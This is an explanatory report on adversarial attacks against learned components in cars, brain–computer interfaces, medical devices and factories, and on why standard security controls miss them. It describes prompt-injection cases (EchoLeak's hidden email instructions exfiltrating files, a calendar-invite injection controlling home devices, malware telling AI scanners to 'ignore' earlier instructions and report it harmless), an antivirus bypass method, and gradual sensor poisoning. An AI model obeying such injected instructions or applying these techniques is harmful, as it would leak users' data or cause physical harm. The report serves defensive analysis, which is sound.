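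The attacker still has to get the pulse into the equipment while somebody is using it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's review notes that some interfaces have a wireless link that doctors use to adjust the settings and that a nearby attacker could exploit. But an attacker who controls that link may be able to send false commands directly, without fooling the model.

The same review cites a benchmark by Meng and colleagues in which white-box and black-box attacks on EEG models were both feasible, though the white-box ones were usually stronger. It also cites Xue and colleagues, who attacked a model that reads muscle signals and later built a detector that caught over 90% of attacks. The review describes the detector as EEG work, but the cited paper's title refers to muscle signals, so the 90% figure should not be applied to brain signals. For EEG, *Adversarial Artifact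 Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) tested several detectors on two datasets and found black-box attacks harder to detect than white-box ones.

A detection rate is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, which the UK review doesn't give. If an artificial hand reads its signal four times a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 144 false alarms an hour.

Designers of these devices already have to cope with errors, because the models are typically right only 70–90% of the time. A wheelchair could wait for three matching readings before it turns. If readings are independent and 20% are wrong at random, three in a row will be wrong 0.8% of the time. Under the same assumption, if an attack changes 90% of readings to the same wrong command, three in a row will be wrong 73% of the time. Repetition therefore works much better against ordinary noise than against an attacker.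 The user would probably notice the chair turning the wrong way, but might have no other way to stop it.

### One flaw in many products

Engineers often protect a machine against a faulty part by adding a second part that does the same job. Suppose a car has two sign detectors, and a certain attack fools each with a probability of 0.1. If they fail independently, the attack fools both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose both detectors use the same foundation model, and when the attack fools one, it also fools the other 80% of the time. The probability that both fail is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The second detector now reduces the risk by only 20%, instead of 90%.

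Products from different companies can also fail together if they share a model. Suppose an attack has a probability of 0.1 of fooling each of 50 products, for an average of five. If the models are unrelated, the chance that it fools 20 or more is about one in 40 million. But suppose all 50 use a base model that the attack fools with a probability of 0.125, and a successful attack carries over to each product 80% of the time. The average is still five, because 50 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 5, but the attack now fools none of the products seven times in eight and about 40 of them one time in eight. An attacker can also buy one product, try attacks until one works, and then use that attack on the other products.

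The 80% is an assumption. In tests by Wang and colleagues, stickers designed to fool one academic detector hid the sign from other academic detectors in 39.1% of pictures on average, and they rarely worked on the cars. Those models had been trained separately. Products built on the same base model should be more alike, but a manufacturer that fine-tunes its copy heavily may make it less similar to the others.

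Robot developers reuse each other's models. OpenVLA, for example, combines a language model from Meta with image-processing models from Meta and Google. A weakness in one of these models could appear in every robot that uses it, and the robot's manufacturer might not know where the weakness came from.

Shared data can also spread a flaw. In *Active Poisoning* (2024), an attacker publishes a poisoned set of EEG recordings, and a developer who uses them to train a brain-computer interface for a new user gets a model with a backdoor. The attack was more efficient when the attacker chose carefully which recordings to poison.

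### Medical devices

The UK review's main example of a dangerous medical device is a set of weaknesses in connected infusion pumps from 2021. Attackers could have changed patients' doses through poorly protected communication links. These were ordinary network flaws with no learned component involved. The review suggests that an AI system watching for odd behaviour might have reduced the danger.

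If a model sets the dose of a drug, an attacker could change the dose by altering the sensor readings the model relies on. A simple limit on the dose can reduce the harm. Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin an hour, and the pump never delivers more than five. An attack that makes the model request 50 units then causes a fivefold overdose instead of a fiftyfold one. That is still dangerous, and the limit doesn't help if the attacker lowers the dose to zero.

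A doctor often makes the final decision about medical images. A slightly altered scan looks unaltered to a person, so a radiologist can still find a tumour that the model missed, but only if they examine the scan before accepting the model's answer. If the hospital uses the model to decide which scans are urgent, an altered scan may make the patient wait longer, even if every later step goes well.

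The review lists wrong diagnoses, wrong doses and missed alarms as possible results of adversarial attacks, but doesn't say how often these attacks succeed. It also cites researchers who have trouble getting implants for security tests because many require a doctor's prescription.

### Factories and models that keep learning

In a factory, a model may predict when a machine will need repair, or adjust a digital twin to match the real equipment. The UK review warns that false data could lead operators to run a damaged machine or shut down a healthy one. It also describes desynchronisation attacks, which cause the twin to stop matching the real machine. The review draws on few measurements, one of which is the poisoning experiment by Ferrag and colleagues described earlier.

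A twin can also catch attacks. Researchers have proposed twins of small power grids that raise an alarm when the real grid behaves differently from the model. But a twin that gets all its data from the sensor under attack will copy the false reading. It needs at least one independent measurement, such as a motor's current in addition to its temperature.

Many such models keep learning after installation, which gives attackers repeated chances to poison them. Suppose a system monitors a machine's temperature, treats last week's average as normal, and raises an alarm at anything more than 5 degrees above it. The average starts at 50. An attacker who controls the sensor reports 54 for a week, which sets off no alarm and becomes the new normal. The attacker then reports 58 the next week, followed by 62, 66 and 70. After five weeks the system accepts 70 degrees as normal, so it won't react if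 the machine actually overheats to that level. A sudden jump from 50 to 70 would have set off the alarm at once. A separate alarm with a fixed limit of 65 degrees would have detected the gradual rise in the fourth week.

If a carmaker collects pictures from its customers' cars and lets the current model label them, a stop sign the model misreads goes into the next training set with the wrong label. An evasion attack can then become a poisoning attack, although people who check the labels may catch the error.

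About half the digital twin papers in the UK review mention blockchain as a protection. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed a reading since it was recorded, but not that the reading was correct. The review warns that poisoned data could stay in a blockchain permanently.

### Pairings with almost no security research

The UK review found no security research on swarm technology with neurotechnology, or on AI with quantum sensing. Only one of the five papers on biological computing and IoT dealt directly with the combination, and the review otherwise relied on research into related technology such as medical implants and wireless sensors. None of the 18 papers on AI and personalised medicine focused on how combining the two affects security.

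The review concludes that combining swarm technology with neurotechnology currently raises no significant security considerations, although some of the neglected pairings had been expected to. A lack of papers on the combination doesn't support that conclusion. A drone swarm controlled through a brain–computer interface would depend on the same kind of model that researchers have already attacked in the control systems of wheelchairs and artificial hands.

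Even research on AI and IoT, the better-studied pairing, only partly supports the idea that convergence creates new weaknesses. The review found "no evidence of a transformative new cyber security paradigm" there. Most of the papers dealt with familiar problems, such as data breaches and malware, which become more serious when many devices are connected. Attacks on the models were an additional problem. The robot and car experiments suggest that convergence mainly changes how much damage a known weakness can do and how much of that damage the surrounding machine can prevent.

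## Why do standard security controls miss these attacks?

Standard security controls mostly check where data came from, whether anyone changed it in transit, and whether it matches a known threat. A road sign with stickers, a false sensor reading or an instruction hidden in an email can pass all of these checks, because the problem is how the model responds to the data. Some controls still limit the damage. They also catch many of the flaws reported in AI products, since most of those are ordinary mistakes in the software around the model.

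### Authentication and access control

Authentication checks who is making a request, and access control checks whether that person or device has permission. A car's sign-recognition software may accept pictures only from the car's own camera. When someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the pictures still come from that camera, and the attacker doesn't need to log in.

People who poison data often have permission to supply it. A contractor who labels photographs has a valid account, a malicious device in federated learning has a valid key, and the owner of a website can publish anything there. In a prompt injection, the file server receives a valid request from a valid account, because an office worker's AI assistant has permission to open her files.

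Access control is still probably the most useful of the standard controls, because it determines how much a hijacked assistant can do. It also stops outsiders from editing private training data, and a service that requires accounts can limit how many queries each customer makes. The review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites researchers who recommend a "zero-trust" design for networks of digital twins, in which devices must prove their identity continuously. These identity checks would expose an impostor's sensor, but a genuine camera pointed at a doctored sign would pass them all.

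### Input validation

Input validation might check that a picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255. An adversarial example passes all of these checks, and so does a photograph of a sign with stickers on it. A range check makes poisoning harder, as in the earlier temperature example, but it still accepts moderately false readings.

Input validation works well against SQL injection because the programmer knows what a field such as a surname should contain and which characters have a special meaning in SQL, whereas English has no such characters. "Please send the tax documents to the address below" could be an attack or a real message from the user's accountant, and a filter that blocked every such sentence would make an AI assistant useless for email. A filter can block known attack phrases, but the attacker can reword them.

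### Encryption, hashing and blockchains

Encryption stops outsiders from reading data. A cryptographic hash or digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the data since it was hashed or signed. None of these helps if the data was false or malicious from the start. Stickers alter the scene before the camera records it, and a malicious email arrives exactly as its author wrote it.

A blockchain extends the same check to a long series of records. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old reading also has to recalculate every later block, and other participants' copies would still show the original. But a blockchain gives the same protection to a reading that was already false when it was recorded.

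The UK review's section on blockchain and AI reports that tamper-proof datasets reduce the risk of poisoning, but its section on digital twins cites a warning by Suhail and Jurdak that blockchain does not guarantee that data are trustworthy at their origin. Both can be true, since tampering with stored records is only one way to poison data. The review also notes that permanent records conflict with people's legal right to have personal data erased.

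Hashes and signatures are more useful for finished models. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes a three-stage scheme. A developer first signs the model so that customers can detect unauthorised changes, then adds a chain of signatures that shows which models and data it came from, and finally attaches formal statements that software can check against a company's policies. This protects a hospital from a model altered after its release, but the signature is still valid if the model already contained a backdoor when the developer signed it.

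### Malware signatures and intrusion detection

Antivirus software compares files with patterns from known malicious programs. An adversarial picture contains no program, a poisoned training document is just text, and a backdoored model is mostly a long list of numbers, with nothing to distinguish the harmful ones. Antivirus software may still recognise other parts of an attack, such as a program that a hijacked agent downloads, or code in a model file, which some formats allow to run as the file loads.

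Intrusion detection looks for known attack traffic or unusual behaviour, but a single adversarial picture produces only an ordinary request and an ordinary answer. Black-box attacks that need thousands of queries are easier to notice, but an attacker can spread them out. If the system raises an alarm at 1,000 queries an hour, an attacker who needs 6,144 queries can send 900 an hour and finish in under seven hours. An attacker who prepares the picture on a substitute model may need only one query to the target.

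A large network makes detection harder still. Ridhawi and colleagues, cited in the UK review, argue that conventional intrusion detection struggles to keep up with the number of devices in future 6G networks with digital twins.

Many detection systems are themselves machine-learning models. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of organisations said they had adopted AI for cyber security, most often to detect phishing (52%) or respond to intrusions and anomalies (46%). An attacker can evade or poison these models like any others. Ferrag and colleagues, for example, poisoned an intrusion detector in their 6G experiment.

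### Inventories, scanning and patching

A software inventory lists the components in a product and their versions, so a manufacturer can look up which products contain a flawed component. An entry for an image-recognition model usually gives its name and version, but not what data it learned from or how it responds to stickers. The inventory becomes useful once someone finds a backdoor in a particular model. Even then, it may not show that the manufacturer's own model is a fine-tuned copy of that one, and it may miss a model that runs on a supplier's computers and can change without notice.

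Vulnerability scanners compare installed software with databases of known flaws, and patches fix the flaws the scanners find. Most evasion weaknesses have no entry in these databases, so a scan can report no problems in a model that a competent attacker could fool.

Scanners can also miss AI flaws that are already on record. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists recorded flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and reports that scanning technology covered only 44% of them. Expel sells security services, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps. The flaws were fixable. Version 1.0.20 fixed one that let an attacker inject commands, and version 2.0.65 fixed one that could leak data.

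### Penetration testing and logging

Penetration testers usually look for weak passwords, open network connections and faulty code. They can attack the model too, but this takes different skills and somebody has to ask for it. It is also hard to tell from the results whether a repair has worked. Suppose the testers find 20 pictures that fool a sign classifier, and the developers retrain it until it gets all 20 right. A second test with the same pictures shows only that those 20 no longer fool the classifier. To find a backdoor, testers would also have to guess its trigger.

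Logs record who did what and when. After an attack on the sign camera, the log may show that the camera sent a picture at 10:42 and that the model output a speed limit with 98% confidence, which looks normal. To find the cause, an investigator needs the picture, but few companies would keep every picture from a camera that produces 16 terabytes a day, like the uncompressed high-definition camera in the earlier example. For a prompt injection, the investigator needs the text the model received as well as the command it issued. For poisoning, the relevant records may date from months before the product went on sale.

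OASIS Open similarly argues that traditional incident response procedures weren't designed for poisoning, prompt injection or model theft. The usual response is to disconnect the infected machine, restore it from a backup and change the passwords, but a backup of a poisoned model is also poisoned.

### The controls compared

The table shows what each control can do on its own. None of them reliably stops any of the three attacks.

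| Control | What it stops | Adversarial example | Poisoned record | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and access control | Log-ins by outsiders | Misses: the genuine camera sends the picture | Helps: excludes outsiders, but not contributors with permission | Helps: limits what a hijacked assistant can do |
| Input validation | Malformed data and SQL commands in a form | Misses: the size and pixel values are normal | Helps: rejects extreme values | Misses: the text is ordinary language |
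| Encryption and hashing | Eavesdropping and undetected changes | Misses: the scene changed before the camera recorded it | Helps: reveals records changed after hashing | Misses: the email arrives as its author wrote it |
| Malware signatures | Known malicious programs | Misses: a picture contains no program | Misses: a record contains no program | Helps: may catch a program that the assistant downloads |
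| Intrusion detection | Known attack traffic | Helps: may notice thousands of test queries | Helps: may notice a sudden change in the data | Helps: may notice an unusual file transfer |
| Software inventory | Continued use of components with known flaws | Misses: lists the model, not its behaviour | Helps: finds products with a model known to be poisoned | Misses: lists the assistant, not what it reads |
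| Scanning and patching | Known flaws in software | Misses: there is usually no entry and no patch | Misses: there is usually no entry and no patch | Helps: fixes flaws in the software around the model |
| Penetration testing | Flaws that testers find in time | Helps: if the testers attack the model | Misses: the testers don't know the trigger | Helps: if the testers try injections |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it supports investigations | Helps: if the system keeps the pictures | Helps: if the developer keeps training records | Helps: if the system keeps the text the model read |

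### No written rule for the right answer

Most of these controls compare something with a written rule or list, such as a list of authorised users, a permitted range or a database of known flaws. A programmer who writes software to sort names can also specify the correct result exactly, since every name must appear once, in alphabetical order. Nobody has a comparable rule for a sign classifier. People understand that it should report a stop sign when there is one, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a stop sign, which is why a model has to be trained for the task.

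Developers use labelled examples instead, but these can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The number of possible 32 by 32 pixel colour images, for example, has about 7,400 digits. If a model gets 10,000 randomly chosen test pictures right, its error rate on similar pictures is probably below 0.03%. That is good evidence about ordinary use, but little evidence about pictures that an attacker has designed to differ from the test pictures in ways that cause errors.

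Developers can write partial rules. Randomised smoothing, for example, is based on the rule that a very small change to a picture should not change the model's answer. But this rule doesn't specify which answer is correct.

The lack of a rule also makes repairs difficult. A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the line that builds the command, but an adversarial picture doesn't exploit any faulty line. The manufacturer could block that picture by its hash, but changing one pixel produces a different hash. Retraining may fix the error but cause others, as in the shop sign example. The remaining option is containment, which means limiting what a wrong answer can do, for example by capping the dose an insulin pump can deliver.

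Another problem is that language models receive instructions and content together. In Cisco's networking terms, AI systems generally don't separate the control plane, which carries instructions, from the data plane, which carries content. A security tool therefore can't apply stricter checks to the instructions alone.

Most ordinary programs also lack a complete specification, and some of their worst flaws come from situations nobody thought to describe. But when one fails, a programmer can usually find the cause and change that part without affecting the rest.

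### A copied email filter

Security staff track known flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each flaw a number and a short description. CVE-2019-20634 is an early record of an attack on a learned component. It concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which scores incoming emails to filter out malicious ones.

According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an email filter included its scores in the headers of emails, the technical information that accompanies each message. An attacker could combine model extraction with evasion by collecting enough of these scores to train a copy of the filter, studying what lowered a message's score, and then writing malicious emails that were more likely to get through.

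The record doesn't fit well into the usual categories. GCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) shows no weakness type in the original entry. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists it under CWE-697, the category for incorrect comparisons, but that hardly describes a filter that an outsider has copied.

The severity score is also questionable. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives it as 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The standard formula adds a value for ease of exploitation (here about 2.2) to one for impact (about 1.4) and rounds up. Exploit Intel's entry lists a slight loss of confidentiality as the only impact. Presumably the assessors counted the leak of information about the filter but not the malicious emails that might follow. Adding a slight loss of integrity would raise the impact to 2.5 and the score to 4.8, which is "medium". A company that patches the most severe flaws first would then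 have dealt with this one sooner.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists no solution or workaround from the vendor, although Proofpoint may have published one elsewhere. Removing the filter's scores from email headers would make the filter harder to copy, but it wouldn't change how the filter responds to an email designed to get past it.

### What the CVE programme accepts

The CVE programme's board considered AI flaws at a workshop in 2024. Participants sorted examples and found no reason to withhold CVE numbers from vulnerabilities in large language models (CVE Program, 2024). In October 2024, the programme presented revised rules that apply to any technology. *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (CVE Program, 2024) describes their approach to cloud services and AI as open.

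Agreeing on individual cases proved harder. The CVE Program (2025) reported in January 2025 that its AI working group had surveyed members about which flaws should get a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results". According to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the group's early conclusion was that prompt injections generally do not qualify if they only get past a filter, but can qualify if they lead to a conventional weakness, such as access to someone else's data.

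By October 2025 the group had drafted guidance on prompt injection and on model files that run code when they load. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models.

For example, GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker read a private issue, which is a discussion of a bug or task. The record lists the affected versions (16.0 onwards) and the fixed versions (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so a scanner can use it like any other record. The update blocked this way of reading private issues, but it can't have made the language model immune to injected instructions.

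MITRE's catalogue of weakness types now has a category for prompt injection, alongside an older one for altered images and sounds. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* classifies prompt injection as a subtype of command injection, which also includes attacks on operating systems through a web form. But the entry warns that an injection from an untrusted third party, like the stranger's email, may have a different root cause and belong in another category. It also recommends validating user input, which has the limits described above.

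Other channels can spread warnings that don't fit a CVE record. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a plan for companies to share details of threats to AI models (Axios, *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025).

More recently, the CVE Program has been busy with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its forum on the subject in July 2026, where participants described a sharp rise in vulnerability reports, including duplicates and false alarms (CVE Program, 2026). Handling these reports takes up the attention of people who would also have to assess flaws in AI itself.

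### Should a model have its own CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should almost never apply to a model. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help people find and fix it. For evasion, extraction and leaks of training data, NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no, because the model is working as designed and every model has the same weakness, so a separate record for each would only repeat what is already known. The possible exception is a deliberate backdoor, which exists in one file that people can identify and replace.

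The Proofpoint case fits this argument. Any filter can be copied if it reveals enough scores, but Proofpoint's product revealed them in email headers, and the company could change that.

NVIDIA also compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the application is at fault for passing on a dangerous query. By this analogy, the application should detect or limit hostile inputs to a model. The argument is more convincing for extraction, where an application can restrict queries and hide scores, than for evasion or prompt injection, because no application can reliably recognise every adversarial picture or injected instruction. NVIDIA also has an interest in placing responsibility on the application, since it publishes its own models.

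Even if NVIDIA is right about what CVEs should cover, its argument supports the UK review's claim about standard controls. A manufacturer that relies on CVE records will learn about faulty software around its model. It will not find a warning that the model itself can be fooled, because that is true of all models and no patch will fix it.

### How new are these vulnerabilities?

The first evidence against these attacks being new comes from vulnerability records. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57% concerned AI. Two-thirds of those (roughly 1,340 records, or 1.05% of the total) were flaws in the software supply chain for AI, and the other third (roughly 670, or 0.52%) involved attacks on AI itself. Standard controls such as patching and access control work on most of the supply chain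 flaws.

The exact numbers are uncertain because a system of AI agents did the classification. If it misplaced just 0.25% of the unrelated records in the smaller group, those errors would account for about 315 of the 670. The numbers depend even more on the definition. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted only 13 confirmed AI-related CVEs in the part of 2025 it covered, including three prompt injections, and four in 2024, all prompt injections.

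These counts also can't show how much of the *risk* comes from ordinary flaws. The CVE programme records specific, fixable problems in products, so it leaves out most evasion weaknesses. For example, the total includes a missing check in the software that loads a sign classifier, but not the classifier's vulnerability to being fooled by stickers.

The history of spam filters is a better argument that these attacks are not new. In 2005 Lowd and Meek showed that adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate email got half of the blocked spam messages past two kinds of statistical filter. If the attacker could test messages on the filter first, 30 words were enough. Attacks on images use the same principle of evasion by many small changes. Companies that ran spam filters coped with these attacks by retraining the filters often and combining them with other checks, such as the sender's reputation.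 The UK review's finding that AI and IoT mostly face familiar threats also counts against novelty.

The term "new class" fits these attacks better as a description of how they can be fixed than of their history or effects. They have precedents, and they cause familiar harms such as wrong results, leaked files and stopped machines. A default password and an SQL injection each have a known fix that removes the weakness completely, but defences against evasion and prompt injection only make the attacks less likely to succeed. By that standard, evasion has the strongest claim to be a separate class. Prompt injection is a mixed case, because many of its consequences come from excessive permissions that ordinary access control can remove. Poisoning is also mixed, because protecting data from tampering is a standard task, but the effects of a few bad records can stay hidden in a trained model in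 a way they can't in a database.

The review's warning matters for converging technologies because a maker of insulin pumps, for example, can't retrain a model every day or tolerate some mistakes as easily as an email company can with its spam filter.

### How many organisations check their AI?

Kumar and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The study was small and predates the widespread use of language models, so it is now mainly useful as history.

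In the World Economic Forum's more recent surveys, the share of organisations with a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and roughly a third had no process at all. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 2026 survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including senior executives, academics and public officials. The respondents have an interest in cyber security, so the share of all organisations with such a process is probably lower.

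The survey question also covered only whether an organisation has a process for assessing the security of its AI tools. A company that just asks its supplier whether customer data are encrypted can truthfully answer yes, though it has learned nothing about evasion or poisoning. The survey therefore doesn't show how often standard controls leave out attacks on models. It does suggest that at least a third of organisations would miss them, since an organisation that checks nothing about its AI is unlikely to have checked for such attacks.

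Concern about AI-related vulnerabilities is more common than checking for them. In the 2026 survey, 87% of respondents said these vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk of the previous year. When asked about generative AI, 34% were most concerned about data leaks, up from 22% a year earlier. The share most concerned about "adversarial capabilities" (attackers' own use of AI) fell from 47% to 29%.

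The World Economic Forum writes that AI creates vulnerabilities "that traditional controls were not designed to address". Yet the basic measures it recommends are mostly traditional ones, namely protecting training data from unauthorised access, installing updates and patches, and using strong authentication and encryption. These measures would have prevented many of the flaws in Maugeri's larger group, but a car with all these protections could still misread a stop sign with stickers on it.

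## Have these attacks been used outside the laboratory?

Criminals have attacked learned components in real products, but few cases are confirmed, and most of those involve simple tricks, such as playing a fake video to a face-recognition system or blurring the logo on a fake login page. Researchers have carried out far more elaborate attacks on commercial products, especially prompt injections, but there is little evidence that criminals have succeeded with them. However, some attacks leave so few traces that they could have happened without anyone noticing.

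### The cases in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes 68 cases in its July 2026 version. MITRE labels 50 of them "exercises", in which researchers or a company's own testers usually attacked a system to show that the attack was possible. The other 18 are "incidents", and the table sorts them by what the attackers did.

| What the attackers did | Incidents | Example |
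|---|---|---|
| Exploited ordinary software flaws, stolen passwords or malicious packages | 6 | A fake software package stole data from developers who installed a test version of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit |
| Deceived a model with false or altered inputs | 4 | Fraudsters played fake videos to a tax office's face-recognition system |
| Fed bad data to a model | 2 | Twitter users taught a Microsoft chatbot to be abusive |
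| Planted instructions for a language model | 2 | Malware contained a message telling AI scanners to report it as harmless |
| Used a model as a tool against somebody else | 2 | Russian state hackers had a language model write commands for their malware |
| Copied a model from its answers | 1 | Three Chinese companies allegedly distilled Claude |
| Got round a model's restrictions | 1 | A group sold access to Microsoft's AI service for making sexual images of celebrities |

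In ten of the 18 incidents, the attackers targeted what a model learns or does. None of the 18 involved a vehicle, a medical device or a factory. About half of the exercises are prompt injections, compared with two of the incidents, neither of which did any known harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their own AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Because the models were the intruders rather than the targets, these incidents are not evidence of attacks on learned components.

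Some cases labelled as incidents or attacks include no reported attack on a model. One "incident" is a researcher's discovery that anyone could register for the private code store of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. The researcher could have tampered with the training data, but MITRE describes no attack on the model. The security company Trend Micro describes one of its own contributions to the catalogue as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classes it as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers had found over 8,000 badly protected online stores of software, which contained more than 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores let outsiders change their contents. An attacker could have altered the models, but the researchers did not report that anybody had.

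*Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an assessment for the UK government by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, adds no new cases to the count. Its summary mentions 23 cases, but its table contains 22, which are the same as the first 22 in ATLAS. Sixteen of them are exercises. The assessment acknowledges that a shortage of real cases limited its conclusions.

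### Products that researchers bypassed

In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify programs as harmful or harmless. According to MITRE, they read Cylance's patents and public talks, then turned on detailed logging in their own copy of the product, which showed how it scored files. They discovered a second model that could overrule the first if a file resembled certain trusted programs. They could trigger this override by adding text copied from a trusted program to the end of a malicious file, and the malware still ran as before.

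The researchers reported that this worked on about 85% of the malicious files they tried, including well-known malware such as Zeus, while Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives both figures and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and sent customers an automatic update three days later. The update removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering.

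Cylance said this fixed the problem completely. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the repair of software flaws, disagreed. It expected that attackers could still use similar tricks on the remaining features, because the weakness is common to machine-learning classifiers. The evidence that the bypass worked is strong because Cylance confirmed it, but neither account reports that criminals used it.

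More recent demonstrations mostly target AI assistants. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions made it look through the victim's files and send sensitive information to the attacker's web address. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past several protections, including one against prompt injection. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that anybody exploited it.

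In another demonstration, in August 2025, the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. If the recipient asked Google's assistant, Gemini, about upcoming events, it read the title, and a later reply such as "Thanks" could trigger the instructions. SafeBreach used this to control windows, a boiler and lights through connected home devices. Convergence makes this kind of harm possible, because the same injection in a chatbot without those connections could only have produced text.

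Demonstrations occasionally affect real users. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on for ClawdBot, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The add-on contained a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command and contact his server. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. O'Reilly used his access only to warn them, but a criminal could have published the same add-on.

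### Fraud against face recognition

The largest known losses come from identity fraud. Starting in 2018, two people got past the Shanghai tax office's face-recognition system and collected $77 million through a fake-invoice scheme. They bought identity details and high-quality photographs on a black market and used software to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking. They then used an app on modified phones to send the system these videos instead of live images from the camera.

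The videos showed the faces of the people whose identities the fraudsters had stolen, so the model didn't need to mistake one face for another. Instead, the system wrongly accepted a recording as a live person. Unlike stickers on a road sign, this attack depended on bypassing the camera, so a reliable check that the pictures came from a genuine camera could have stopped it.

In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He made fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in various wigs. When the identity-checking company ID.me asked for a selfie to compare with the licence, he wore the same wig. The comparison was correct, since both photographs showed the same man, and the weak point was the check on the licence. ID.me and the state eventually noticed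 the fraud, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The conviction makes this case some of the firmest evidence in the catalogue, but weak evidence of a new class of vulnerability, because people used forged documents long before face recognition.

By 2024 criminals could buy ProKYC, a tool that produces fake identity documents and fake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE describes how a buyer could use it but doesn't say how many accounts buyers have opened with it.

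### Altered logos on phishing pages

Phishing pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords, and security companies use image classifiers to recognise the copied logos and login forms. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of one commercial detector to find out whether phishers were trying to fool it. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 possible attempts at evasion.

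The tricks were crude. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Some pages combined several tricks, and others left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. According to MITRE, pages with altered logos fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the detector caught them.

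Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the phishers probably didn't calculate gradients, but this is uncertain because a finished page seldom reveals how its maker chose the changes. Their sample is also limited to pages that the detector was unsure about, whereas a calculated adversarial example often makes a model very confident in the wrong answer. A page like that would have passed as harmless without reaching an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that none of them use anything more advanced.

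### Two cases of poisoned data

In 2020 the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone had uploaded many versions of the same program to VirusTotal, a website where security companies share suspicious files. The versions had identical creation times, and their code was 74–98% similar. McAfee's researchers found that the uploader had used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code.

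Most of the resulting files didn't run, but several security companies began to classify them as ransomware. A model trained on these files could learn to recognise the marks left by the rewriting tool instead of the ransomware itself. MITRE treats the case as poisoning, but it names no culprit or motive and reports no measured decline in any detector's performance. The uploader may only have been testing the tool, so the case is best regarded as a suspected attack.

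The evidence is much firmer for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so users of the online forum 4chan organised a campaign to send it racist and abusive messages. They also used a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. Tay began to abuse other users, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours and apologised. Some of the abuse was probably repetition, so it's hard to say how much of it Tay had learned.

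Everyone could see what had gone wrong with Tay. Neither case resembles the hidden backdoors that researchers have planted in language models, and the catalogue contains no confirmed attack of that kind.

The catalogue also has no incidents in which someone planted web pages to bias what AI assistants tell people. This could still be happening without being reported. A company that posts many flattering reviews of its own product online, hoping assistants will repeat them, may look more like an advertiser than an attacker, and its victims may have no reason to report a security incident.

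### Prompt injections that failed

In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware on VirusTotal that contained a message telling any language model that scanned the code to ignore its earlier instructions and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The message didn't work on the models Check Point tried. The malware, called Skynet, also seemed unfinished, because it collected files from the computer it ran on but only displayed them on the screen. Skynet shows that somebody was experimenting with prompt injection, but it has no known victims.

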